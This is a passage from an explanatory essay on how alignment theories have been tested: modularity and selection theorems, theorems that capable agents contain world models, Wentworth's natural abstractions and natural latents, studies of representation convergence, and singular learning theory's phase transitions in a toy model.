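Another experiment tests the team's theories, which implied that modular solutions lie in broader regions of the loss landscape, where parameters can change more before the loss rises. The experimenter trains networks to zero loss on the same task, picks some that are more modular than others, changes the parameters of each slightly and measures how quickly the loss rises. The team had tried this on the retina task and reported that the prediction seemed to hold, though they wanted replications. If it holds generally, and if optimisers tend to settle in broad regions,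 ordinary training would favour modules even when the goal never changes.

A later post in *Selection Theorems* relates breadth to something else, the size and number of "orthogonal features" in the network. (Singular learning theory has its own measure of this sort of breadth, the local learning coefficient.)

The idea for a third experiment came up in the comments. Networks may become modular simply because they have more parameters. A network with 100 parameters has 4,950 pairs that might interact, while one with a million has about 500 billion. An optimiser can't tune that many interactions, so the only good solutions it can find may be ones where most of them are close to zero. A team member liked how neatly this would explain why tiny networks are tangled while animals and large networks are modular.

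But the team already believed those facts, and Filan's repeated experiments had cast doubt on the one about large networks. The proposed test was to measure modularity in larger and larger image-recognition networks. The team also suggested giving the larger networks harder tasks, but this would weaken the test because the harder tasks might explain any rise in modularity. Keeping the task fixed and comparing each network with randomly wired ones of the same size would be a better test.

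When the team published the list, they had tried only the second of the three. They had refined their theory faster than anyone could test it, and they didn't yet have a measurement that could settle the question.

### Looking for better coordinates

By 2024, Bushnaq was working on interpretability at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) addresses the measurement problem. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a graph with neurons as its nodes may hide a network's modules. The paper presents a way to find better nodes, each a weighted sum of activations.

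For each layer, the method first drops the directions in which the activations hardly vary. It then works backwards from the output, measuring how strongly each remaining direction affects the next layer. It drops the directions that have no effect and rotates the others so that each one should influence as few features in the next layer as possible. The researchers can then draw a new graph, with lines between features according to how strongly one influences another, and search for the grouping with the highest Q, the same score as before.

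For a single input, the rotation gives the sparsest possible pattern of influences. Bushnaq and colleagues hadn't proved that it does so for a whole dataset, so they tested it on a small transformer that does modular addition (clock arithmetic), an image classifier and two small language models, Tinystories-1M and GPT2-small. They compared it with principal component analysis, a standard method that picks out the directions in which activations vary most. To see how many connections a network needed, they deleted them from the weakest upwards until its performance suffered.

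On the addition and image networks, the new features were more relevant to the computation and interacted more sparsely than the principal components. On the language models, the method brought no substantial improvement. The features still interacted densely, though slightly less so in some cases, and they were no easier to interpret. The paper concludes that the method in its current form is not applicable to large language models.

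This doesn't show that language models lack modules, because the method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues knew that networks might instead represent many more features than dimensions by letting the features overlap, but they chose to test the simpler possibility first. If language models do this, no rotation will separate the features.

The question had also changed. In 2022 the team wanted to know what kind of training produces modules, while the 2024 paper is about which features of a finished network a researcher should look at to find its modules. The second question had to be answered first, because nobody can test whether changing goals produce modules while two reasonable measures disagree about whether a network has any. The original theory had been neither confirmed nor refuted.

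### Proving that capable agents contain world models

Other selection theorems are about agents that do well at their tasks, and their conclusions are easier to state precisely. One is the Good Regulator theorem of 1970. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it proves much less than its slogan about controllers carrying models. It shows, under strong assumptions, that an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must act deterministically. An agent that always does the same thing acts deterministically, but hardly anyone would say it has a model of the world.

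Richens and Everitt had proved a stronger result in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). An agent must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data if it still performs well under a large enough set of changes to that process, such as changes in how often a hidden cause occurs. For an optimal agent, the model is exact.

The 2025 theorem concerns agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has a fixed, finite set of states. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Its *world model* is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A goal's *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order. The *failure rate*, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible success rate. With a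 δ of 10%, it achieves every goal at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would. (Alex Turner's first theorems about power-seeking, by contrast, were about optimal agents.)

If a deterministic agent has a failure rate of at most δ on all goals up to depth n, then its choices alone are enough to estimate every P, with an error no larger than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
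|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 10% | 75 percentage points |
| 50% | 51 | 10% | 10.5 points |
| 50% | 501 | 10% | 3.3 points |
| 50% | 51 | 90% | 32 points |
| 50% | 5,001 | 90% | 3.2 points |
| 1% | 51 | 10% | 2.1 points |

The 75-point bound in the first row is uninformative, because an estimate of a 50% probability can't be off by more than 50 points. The estimate improves with deeper goals, even for an agent that is only a tenth as successful as it could be. In the last row, the error can be twice as large as the probability, so the agent might not know that this event ever happens. The paper also proves that we can learn nothing this way from an agent that only pursues goals one step ahead.

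In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose that pushing a button opens a door 30% of the time. The agent has to push it ten times and bet on whether the door will open at most r times or more than r times. Its first action shows which bet it has chosen. When r is 2, a good agent bets on "more than two", which has a 62% chance, and when r is 3, it bets on "at most three", which has a 65% chance. The experimenter tries each value of r in turn, sees the agent switch at 3, and estimates the probability as roughly three in ten. A worse agent gives a rougher estimate. One with a 50% failure rate could switch at 2, 3 or 4.

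Richens and colleagues tried a version of this in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, ten agents for each amount, and gave them goals of various depths. With 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, then levelled off at 0.031. With only 500 steps, the error was still 0.155 at depth 600. The remaining error probably came from the agents, which couldn't have learned the probabilities exactly from so little experience.

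Every group of agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A useful finding was that the method still worked, because their average failure rate was low. But the experiment couldn't test the main claim, that an agent needs a world model, because the researchers had built one into every agent. The agents estimated the environment's probabilities from experience and planned with them. The experiment showed that someone who sees only an agent's choices can recover a model known to be there.

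### What the theorem rules out

To contradict the theorem, a network would have to succeed at deep goals while making choices that implied badly wrong probabilities. The proof shows that this is impossible in any environment that meets the assumptions. The bets test for the environment's probabilities, and any system that chooses well enough must contain those probabilities in some form. So even a huge lookup table containing the right first move for every goal would count as having a world model.

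The theorem therefore predicts very little about what a researcher will see inside a network. Richens and colleagues note that activations determine what a network does, so the information must be somewhere in them. But it could be in a form that no existing tool can find, so searching the activations and finding nothing that looked like a model would not disprove the theorem. The paper also does not claim that the agent uses its model to plan.

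A mentee could still derive a prediction by using the theorem in reverse. Suppose a door opens 50% of the time, but an agent's bets on goals up to depth 51 imply that it opens 80% of the time. According to the formula, an agent that achieves more than about 11% of the best possible success rate on every one of these goals can't be off by 30 points. So this agent must achieve about 11% or less of the best possible rate on at least one of them. The mentee could write this prediction down after seeing only the agent's first moves, then test it by letting the agent attempt the goals. Someone who had seen the agent do well at short tasks might not expect such a failure.

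For now, a test like this needs a toy environment. Nobody can list all the states a language model might encounter while using a web browser, and the model's input includes only part of the current state.

### Agents that randomise, forget or sometimes fail

Two papers from 2026 relax these assumptions. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes of the agent foundations group Dovetail asks whether an agent could avoid learning about its environment by acting randomly. This is plausible because randomised algorithms often solve problems with less understanding than deterministic ones need.

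He proves that it can't, as long as its failure rate is below 50%. The limit is there because an agent that knows nothing about the door can still choose between "at most r" and "more than r" by tossing a coin. It will win half the time, and no agent can win more than 100% of the time, so its failure rate on these bets is never above 50%.

Below the limit, randomness makes the estimate less precise. For an event with a probability of 50%, goals of depth 51 and a failure rate of 10%, Cifuentes's formula allows an error of about 19 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for a deterministic agent. He also extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that can manage only a much smaller set of goals.

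*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) covers agents that do well on average but fail completely at some goals, like those in the 2025 experiment. Its bound on the average error has one part that shrinks as the agent makes more attempts and another that depends on the agent's average failure rate and doesn't shrink with more attempts. With 400 attempts and an average failure rate of 4%, one choice of the free constant gives about 9 points for the first part and 6 for the second, plus a small remainder. The second part makes sense because an agent allowed to fail at a few goals may never learn what those goals test.

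Nayebi shows that an agent that can't see everything needs memory to do well. Suppose two histories look the same at the moment but require different bets. An agent that remembers them as the same must bet the same way in both, and will lose more than it should in at least one. To do well on average, it has to distinguish most such histories in its memory. The pole on the cart is an example, because it can be at the same angle at two moments but falling at different speeds.

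Nayebi cites Wentworth's work as the model for his kind of argument, and one of his results addresses the question the 2022 team started with. If an agent's tests fall into separate blocks, good performance selects for what he calls informational modularity. This is closer than a count of connections to the definition that Wentworth and the team wanted. But it concerns the information an agent has to keep, and a network could keep that information in separate parts even if its weights didn't divide into modules. Anyone testing the result in a trained network would still have to decide how to measure informational modularity.

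## Natural abstractions: a hypothesis called empirical whose tests kept being postponed

The theorems about world models apply to environments whose possible states someone has already listed. Real learners get no such list and have to find their own way to divide the world into things worth tracking. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many different learners converge on the same low-dimensional summaries of the world. For example, a metal gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. If the hypothesis is right, a person and a neural network that had to deal with gearboxes would both end up using that angle.

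This would be very good news for alignment. People care about things like trees and other people, so anyone who wants an AI system to pursue human aims has to refer to those things. That would be much easier if the system already had the same concepts. Wentworth wrote at the start that the hypothesis was ultimately empirical and would need testing. In April 2021 he announced a project to build the tools for those tests.

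### A thermometer for abstractions

He split the hypothesis into smaller claims. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, his update after six months of work, lists a type of experiment for each.

| Claim | What it means | Planned experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | The information about a system that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system | Simulate something realistic in detail and measure the size of the summary |
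| Human-compatibility | These summaries are the concepts people use every day | Check whether people recognise the summaries that come out of such a simulation |
| Convergence | Many kinds of learner use roughly the same summaries | Train a network in a simulated world whose abstractions are known, and look for them inside it |

Wentworth considered abstractability and human-compatibility empirical questions. He hoped to settle convergence largely by proving selection theorems about which learners learn which summaries, and to use experiments to find cases the theorems missed. Ultimately he wanted something like a thermometer for abstractions, a tool anyone could point at a system to read off the summaries that matter elsewhere.

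An early version used linear systems, in which every variable is a weighted sum of others plus noise. Wentworth generated a random network of these variables and picked two distant regions of 110 variables each. Between three and ten numbers, depending on how one counts, were enough to summarize the information one region gave about the other. This supports abstractability for that system, but the experiment couldn't test human-compatibility because nobody has everyday concepts for the parts of a random network.

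Realistic systems are much harder. Even a very crude model of a chair leg, with 20 patches of wood that can each be in ten states, would need a table of 10²⁰ entries to list the probability of every combination. Wentworth planned to avoid such tables by treating complicated systems as linear within small regions. He expected this to start a fast cycle of building, testing and theorising.

The plan failed because of chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they drown out almost all other information, and Wentworth thinks of an abstraction as the information that survives. A linear approximation covers only a small region, but the path of a chaotic system keeps making long excursions out of that region and returning close to where it started. Linear approximations therefore couldn't show which information chaos would wipe out, and Wentworth went back to "glacially slow theorizing."

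His favourite result from this period was the Telephone Theorem, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. In a system surrounded by nested layers, each layer can contain only as much information about the centre as the previous layer passed on, so the amount falls as we move outwards and eventually levels off. Wentworth argued that only quantities that are exactly equal in different layers can carry the information that remains in the limit. Similarly, the total energy of gas in a sealed box is conserved over time, while chaos wipes out information about the molecules' positions. Searching for such quantities is hard, but far easier than filling in the table.

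He also generalised the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem from statistics, hoping to show that abstractions always lead to probability distributions of a convenient form. He later told reviewers that his proof of this link was wrong and that he thought the claim was 80% likely to be false.

At the end of the six months, Wentworth felt very close to having a program that would take in a simulation and print out its abstractions. Trying to build one had taught him something about chaos. His method, which used linear approximations, had failed, but the world could still be full of natural abstractions that such approximations can't find, so the hypothesis was almost as untested as before.

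### A thousand flips of a coin

Wentworth later developed a simpler definition with his collaborator David Lorell. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, divide whatever we can observe into parts, such as X₁ and X₂. A *latent*, Λ, is a variable that a model uses to explain the observations without observing it directly. A *natural latent* has to meet two conditions. *Mediation* means that once we know Λ, the parts reveal nothing more about each other:

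P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

*Redundancy* means that we can work out Λ from either part alone:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Here H(Λ | X₁) is the average number of bits of information about Λ still missing after we see X₁. In the ideal case, ε is zero.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times. Let the first 500 flips be X₁ and the rest X₂. While we don't know the bias, each half helps us predict the other, since 300 heads in the first suggest about 300 in the second. Once we know that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the first half no longer helps us predict the second, so the bias mediates exactly between X₁ and X₂.

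It is also approximately redundant. When we estimate a bias p from n flips, the typical error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For a fair coin and 500 flips, this is about 0.022, so we can estimate the bias to within about 0.02 from either half. The division into halves matters because if each flip were a separate part, the bias would still mediate, but we could learn very little about it from a single flip.

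No finite number of flips reveals the bias exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a simpler variable, which is the side of the coin that came up more often in the first of two batches of 1,000 flips. Someone who has seen only the second batch can nearly always tell which side that was. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits and comes mainly from coins that are very close to fair.

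Either condition is easy to meet without the other. The complete record of the first 500 flips mediates between the halves, because once we have it, we can learn nothing more from the first half. But we can't work it out from the second half, so it isn't redundant. The number seven is redundant, since we can write it down without looking at any flips, but it doesn't mediate, because knowing it gives us no information about them.

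The reason for wanting both mediation and redundancy is a theorem about translation. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂, but their models may otherwise be completely different. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his turns out to be, if and only if hers is natural. Everything the two parts share has to pass through Bob's latent, so if Alice's latent can be worked out from either part alone, it can be worked out from Bob's. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob might use the raw record of either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, and Alice's latent is a function of each only if it is redundant.

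### What two networks should have in common

A mentee could turn this into a prediction by training two small networks on coin flips. Each training example would be 1,000 flips of a coin with a random bias, and the network would predict the last 500 from the first 500. Each network would train on a different set of a million coins.

If a network predicts as well as possible, its activations after 500 flips must contain everything that could help predict the rest, so they mediate between the halves. According to the theorem, the mentee should then be able to compute the coin's approximate bias from either network's activations. The mentee can also predict that if one network reads the first half of a new coin's flips and the other reads the second half, the two computed biases should typically differ by about 0.03, because each has an independent error of 0.022.

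This is a derived prediction, but like the one about the pole's speed, anyone who knows some statistics would make it without having heard of natural latents. It is also hard to fail, because a network that stored all 500 flips in order would pass. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems that can pass on only a little information to keep the natural latent and drop the rest, but they offer this as an intuition without proving it. The theorem also doesn't identify where networks will disagree. If thermometers in two towns only roughly track each other, they may have no natural latent, and Alice loses her guarantee, but two networks might still learn the same thing about the towns.

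For networks trained on photographs or text, the mentee would need further auxiliary assumptions, including one about the choice of variables. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who reviewed Wentworth's work in March 2023, give the example of two particles that are always on the same side of a line. Either particle's position shows which side they are on, so this information is redundant. But a physicist could equally well describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them, and then only the midpoint shows the side, so the redundancy is gone. Wentworth answered that in our universe things mostly affect what is near them, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world up. One reviewer was tentatively sceptical, because midpoints and distances seemed to him a perfectly reasonable description.

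Another assumption is that Alice and Bob make identical predictions, whereas networks trained on different finite sets of photographs agree only roughly. A reader of the review added that anyone making a claim about what all minds learn has to consider how they learn, including how much data and computation each abstraction takes.

The third problem is that, as with the world models of capable agents, the information could be encoded in a network's activations in a form that no practical method would reveal, much as an encrypted message is useless without the key. The reviewers raised this problem too, and Wentworth, who had spent most of the previous month on it, agreed that it was a real gap.

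### Where were the experiments?

Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed the project almost two years after Wentworth announced it and found that there had still been no major empirical test. This worried them because he had developed the theory in order to run tests, and in April, September and December of 2021 he had sounded optimistic about running them soon. Meanwhile, interpretability researchers had been comparing trained networks without any such theory, with mixed results. Different image networks often contained similar circuits, but networks trained on a small algebra task learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and data order.

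The reviewers also disputed Wentworth's estimate that the core theory was 80% finished. His theorems didn't show that the summaries are low-dimensional, which is the whole content of abstractability. And although he had hoped that other people would tidy up his proofs, nobody had done so for about a year and a half, until the reviewers formalised two of them. (Lang did his share as a MATS participant.)

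Wentworth agreed with most of the theoretical criticisms. On experiments, he replied that he had run some fairly simple checks on digit classifiers the previous summer, and that he runs experiments when they help him find the right answers, not to produce impressive evidence for other people. He also referred to his argument that experiments rarely measure what the experimenter intends. He wrote that he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it was in a form that outsiders could check, and that the details he hadn't worked out were the ones where it is hard to tell whether an experiment measures the right thing.

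This argument has some merit. Someone who doesn't yet know what an abstraction is can't count the abstractions that two networks share, and the selection theorems team had the same problem with modules. But a theorist can always say that the definition isn't ready, and until it is, no result can count against the hypothesis. The reviewers suspected that more precision would have led him to useful results sooner, while he worried that premature precision would lock in the wrong definition.

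Nate Soares also published a review. He had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wanted Wentworth to succeed. During a journey they shared, which lasted about 36 hours, he spent much of the time asking Wentworth questions. He wanted to know what the mathematics implied about windows, which seem like an obvious candidate for a natural abstraction. He objected that there are only finitely many windows, while the theorem he examined applied only to an infinite number of variables, and he couldn't find a version that behaved well for a finite number. He also noticed that the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem assumes that a small summary of the data exists, but he wanted an explanation of why such summaries exist. Wentworth acknowledged that this was a big gap he hadn't been paying enough attention to.

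Soares found these problems without running an experiment, by insisting on an answer for a small, specific case. His objection also explains why the tests took so long. Trained networks have finitely many parts, so a theorem about infinitely many variables doesn't imply anything about them. The 2025 theorem is an improvement because it works with as few as two variables and has explicit error terms.

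### A mentee collects the evidence

Soon after the project began, a participant in an early MATS cohort went through existing results from several fields and asked whether each one supported the natural abstractions hypothesis. The participant ran no experiments and had no stake in Wentworth's mathematics. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, supervised the work, which came out in December 2021.

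Several findings seemed to count against the natural abstractions hypothesis. One neuron in an image classifier responded to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and spiders' legs. Image classifiers relied more on texture than people do, and changes too small for a person to notice could fool them. Another finding seemed to support the hypothesis. The image-and-text model CLIP had a neuron that responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider".

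The participant explained most of the unfavourable results with an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who had suggested that networks become harder to understand as they improve, then easier again as their concepts approach human ones. A classifier that confuses cats with cars might be in the hard-to-understand stage. This could well be true, but the participant applied the idea after seeing the results, and it would fit almost any odd behaviour in a network that is worse than people at its task.

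In one case the participant went further and suggested that networks trained on video should rely on shape more than networks trained on still images, because moving objects reveal their shapes. This prediction could have turned out wrong, but it came from thinking about what the training data contain, and someone who had never heard of natural abstractions might have made it too. Wentworth commented that most of the evidence section consisted of objections to the hypothesis and replies to them, with little about why anyone should expect it to be true. He also conceded that the large differences in values between cultures were the main kind of argument that made him doubt whether human values are a natural abstraction.

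### Measuring convergence in trained networks

Machine learning researchers have since tested convergence on a much larger scale. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow, they converge toward a shared representation of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes and re-examines the main experiment, which used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, the researchers listed the ten other images that a vision model placed closest to it, and the ten other captions that a language model placed closest to its caption. The score is the fraction of items the two lists share, averaged over all the images. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. One pair of models tested in the paper scored 0.135, which means the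 lists shared 1.35 of their ten items on average. Huh and colleagues had found that stronger language models scored higher.

Three years before this result, Wentworth had claimed that learners converge, so he can fairly say he expected something like it. Wentworth and Lorell cite it as evidence that modern networks largely share their internal representations. But the theory of natural latents doesn't imply a score of 0.135, or that the score should rise with a model's ability. The theory would have fitted equally well if the lists had shared an average of five items out of ten, or of half an item.

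The result itself has also become less secure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Many similarity scores rise with a representation's width (how many numbers it contains). In a simple case with 1,000 inputs, two unrelated representations score about 0.01 if each is ten numbers wide and about 0.1 if each is 100 numbers wide. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. This gives 144 chances of a lucky match between two 12-layer networks and 2,304 between two 48-layer networks.

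To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that images were no longer paired with their own captions, then recalculated the scores, including the search for the best match. They counted only similarity that exceeded what the shuffled data produced. This correction removed most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of the data. The networks still matched on which items were neighbours, though not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on these neighbour relationships.

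Koepke and colleagues doubt even that. In a collection of only 1,024 images, two cars may be neighbours in a vision model because there is nothing closer. When they increased the number of images to 15 million, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger collection, a car's nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car in the same pose, while its caption's nearest neighbour in the language model might be about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the size of the collection can't explain the whole fall. The agreement between images and text held up only when the researchers raised the number of neighbours to a hundredth of the collection, or 150,000 out of 15 million. Neighbourhoods of that size capture broad categories. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about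 a hundredth, so in their view the earlier studies had measured agreement on broad categories.

They also used 55 language models to check whether the trend with ability had continued. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the original study's trend line predicted newer models' scores less accurately than guessing the average of those scores would have. The trend partly continued on two of the language measures that Huh and colleagues had used.

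A short caption such as "a red sports car" conveys the object's category but not its pose, so the category is redundant between image and caption and the pose is not. Someone who took the theory of natural latents seriously might therefore have expected vision and language models to agree on categories and disagree on poses. This closely matches what Koepke and colleagues found, but it is easy to say in hindsight. Had the models agreed about everything, the same person could have pointed out that language contains a great deal of information about the world.

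A stricter version of this idea predicts that if missing information causes the disagreement, longer captions should reduce it. Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Agreement rose at first but stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. They also compared how pairs of models ranked the distances between all pairs of images, and a vision model and a language model reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. They attribute the remaining gap to the fine structure within categories. Their figures don't fit this explanation perfectly, since agreement within categories reached 77–85% of the vision models' level, about the same as agreement on how the categories themselves are arranged.

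### Similar distances and shared information

These results don't contradict the natural latents theorem, though they look bad for convergence. Similarity scores measure which items a network places near each other, and that can differ between networks that contain the same information. Suppose two networks store people's heights and weights, one with height in centimetres and the other in metres. Anna is 180 cm tall and weighs 80 kg, Ben is 182 cm and 90 kg, and Carl is 195 cm and 81 kg. Anna's nearest neighbour is Ben in the network that uses centimetres. In the other, differences in height hardly count, so her nearest neighbour is Carl. Yet multiplying the heights in metres by 100 converts the second network's data into the first's.

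*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) studies this problem in general. It proposes that researchers ask which of a series of criteria, ordered from weaker to stronger, two models meet, instead of asking whether they match. One of its theorems concerns linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Because the reconstruction step can undo any reversible stretching of the compressed version, good reconstruction alone doesn't determine the distances within that version. The training procedure determines whether separate runs produce the same distances. This is a checkable claim about particular trained networks, and it addresses the gap about encoding that the 2023 reviewers pointed out.

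A fairer test of natural latents would measure how well someone can compute one network's variables from another's. Koepke and colleagues cite several experiments of roughly this kind. In one, a linear map connected a vision model to a language model without retraining either. In another, a rotation translated between separately trained models that each handle both images and text. They warn that such results come from restricted settings and don't scale to realistic data. And a successful translation shows only that two networks share some information. To connect it with the theory, a researcher would have to say beforehand which variables are natural latents of the data and predict that those will translate better than the rest.

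Some recent work predicts where agreement will be stronger. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how closely different vision models agree about each image, then uses this measure to choose images, and finds that the choice changes how well vision models align with language models. So agreement among models trained only on images helps predict their agreement with models trained only on text. The natural abstraction hypothesis might lead someone to expect this sort of pattern, but the measure is statistical and doesn't use mediation or redundancy.

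*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a prediction from the Platonic hypothesis. If certain factors, such as a model's size, push models toward an ideal representation of reality, and human brains share that representation, then models with more of each factor should resemble brains more closely. The claim about brains is an auxiliary assumption, and if the prediction fails, that assumption might be the reason. Still, the paper predicts a direction for each factor before any comparison with the brain data. In 2021, the MATS participant had proposed comparing networks with brains but hadn't worked out what the comparison should show.

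### Natural latents and condensation now

*Natural abstractions*, an entry in Shallow Review's directory of alignment research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on the theory. It names Wentworth, Lorell and Sam Eisenstat, among others. Eisenstat has developed a separate theory of concepts called condensation, which Abram Demski has also written about. The entry describes the aim as a theory of how a system learns concepts and when two systems can translate each other's concepts. The outputs it lists include the mathematical work and the paper by Huh and colleagues.

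The mathematics of natural latents has improved a good deal since 2023. Wentworth and Lorell now have a short definition, a proof that connects it to translation, and errors they can calculate for a real coin. They describe the conditions as a first step and hope others will build on them "both theoretically and empirically." Their paper contains no experiment on a trained network. For evidence that networks converge, they rely on Huh and colleagues and on the fact that people can often merge two networks into one that works.

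A mentee could run the coin experiment with little effort, and it would at least show whether the definition can be applied to activations. A more interesting experiment would be to find data whose natural latent a statistician wouldn't think to look for, calculate that latent, and only then look inside the networks.

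## Singular learning theory: from a theorem about Bayesian learning to measurements on transformers

No one has yet tested Wentworth and Lorell's theorem in an experiment on a trained network. Singular learning theory also began with theorems, but researchers have been able to test it because it provides a number they can calculate exactly for some small networks and estimate for large ones. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory over about twenty years with his students and collaborators. It describes Bayesian learners, which assign a probability to every possible setting of a model's parameters and update those probabilities as data come in. Daniel Murfet of the University of Melbourne, who proposed applying the theory to alignment, recalls in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that it was an extremely niche subject when his group took it up.

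### Why many parameter settings give the same function

Much of ordinary statistics assumes that changing a model's parameters changes its predictions. A straight line through some data has a slope and a height, and changing either one moves the line. Neural networks break this assumption. Many of them use ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. If we double the parameters going into such a neuron and halve the ones coming out, the network computes the same function.

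That trick works in every ReLU network, so it is not evidence of what a particular network has learned, but other kinds of freedom are. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that doesn't switch on for any input. The parameters on its output can take any value without affecting what the network computes. A network that solves its task without using that neuron therefore has more freedom than one that needs it.

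The *local learning coefficient*, λ, measures this freedom near a particular solution and is lower when there is more of it. Suppose the loss near a solution is a sum of ten squares, one for each parameter. All ten parameters have to stay close to their best values, and λ is 10/2, or 5. If only eight appear in the sum, the other two are free and λ is 4.

The general definition uses volume. Take all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the solution's. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly like

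ε^λ

For a single parameter x with loss x², making ε a hundred times smaller makes the permitted interval ten times shorter, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is x⁴, the interval gets only about three times shorter and λ is 1/4. λ is a more precise version of the breadth that the selection theorems team tried to relate to modularity.

### Trading accuracy against simplicity

After seeing n samples, a Bayesian learner has a *posterior*, a probability distribution over all the parameter settings. Consider a region of settings whose best solution has loss L and coefficient λ. The posterior probability of the region is proportional to e^(−F), where F is its *free energy*:

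F ≈ n × L + λ × log n

The first term measures how badly the region's best solution fits the n samples. The second term comes from the volume of settings that fit about as well as that solution. With n samples, a learner can't reliably distinguish settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n, so this volume is roughly (1/n)^λ. Its negative natural logarithm is λ × log n.

Suppose region A has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 10, while region B has a loss of 0.09 and a coefficient of 50. B fits the data better but requires the learner to set many more parameters correctly.

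| Samples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | More probable region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 169 | 435 | A |
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 1,361 | A |
| 42,600 | 4,367 | 4,367 | about equal |
| 100,000 | 10,115 | 9,576 | B |

The switch is abrupt. A thousand samples before the crossing, the odds favour A by about 8,500 to 1, and a thousand samples after it, they favour B about as strongly. Researchers call this a *phase transition*, by analogy with water freezing.

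The formula leaves out terms that hardly change as n grows. If they added 20 to B's free energy, the crossing would move from about 42,600 samples to about 44,800. With only a few hundred samples, such terms can matter much more.

### From Bayesian learners to gradient descent

The formula implies that a Bayesian learner should begin with simple, inaccurate solutions and jump to more complex, accurate ones, with each jump lowering the loss and raising the coefficient. Anyone who knows the losses and coefficients can also calculate roughly when a jump will happen. Watanabe's theorems show that the loss on new data exceeds the best achievable loss by about λ/n. For region A after 1,000 samples, the excess is about 0.01.

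Engineers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows a single path through the parameters, rather than with Bayesian learning. To apply the theory, a researcher has to assume that SGD visits solutions in roughly the same order as the posterior, with training steps corresponding to samples. Murfet says that no rigorous argument supports this assumption. SGD might never make a jump that the posterior makes, because the two regions are far apart or separated by a region of high loss. The researcher also has to assume that n is large enough for the approximation to hold, and that the loss is smooth enough for the theorems to apply, which strictly speaking it isn't in a ReLU network.

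As Hoogland describes the method, researchers model SGD as if it were Bayesian learning, derive predictions for the Bayesian case, and then check whether these hold for networks trained with SGD. In a small enough network, they can also sample the posterior itself, which removes the need to treat SGD as Bayesian.

### Five corners or six

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) studies a network that compresses six numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct all six. Only one of the six is non-zero in each input. The network represents each of the six by an arrow in a plane, and in many of its solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A hexagon solution represents all six numbers, while a pentagon solution leaves one out.

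The researchers worked out that the pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a coefficient of 7, and that the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a coefficient of 8.5. The coefficients differ by 1.5 because the hexagon fixes three more parameters, namely the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and an offset that goes with it. According to their calculation from the free energy formula, the posterior should switch from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 samples. They then drew samples from the posterior, using ten datasets for each value of n, and counted the corners. The switch happened between 600 and 700. (Their counting method made some mistakes, and became increasingly unreliable below 400.)

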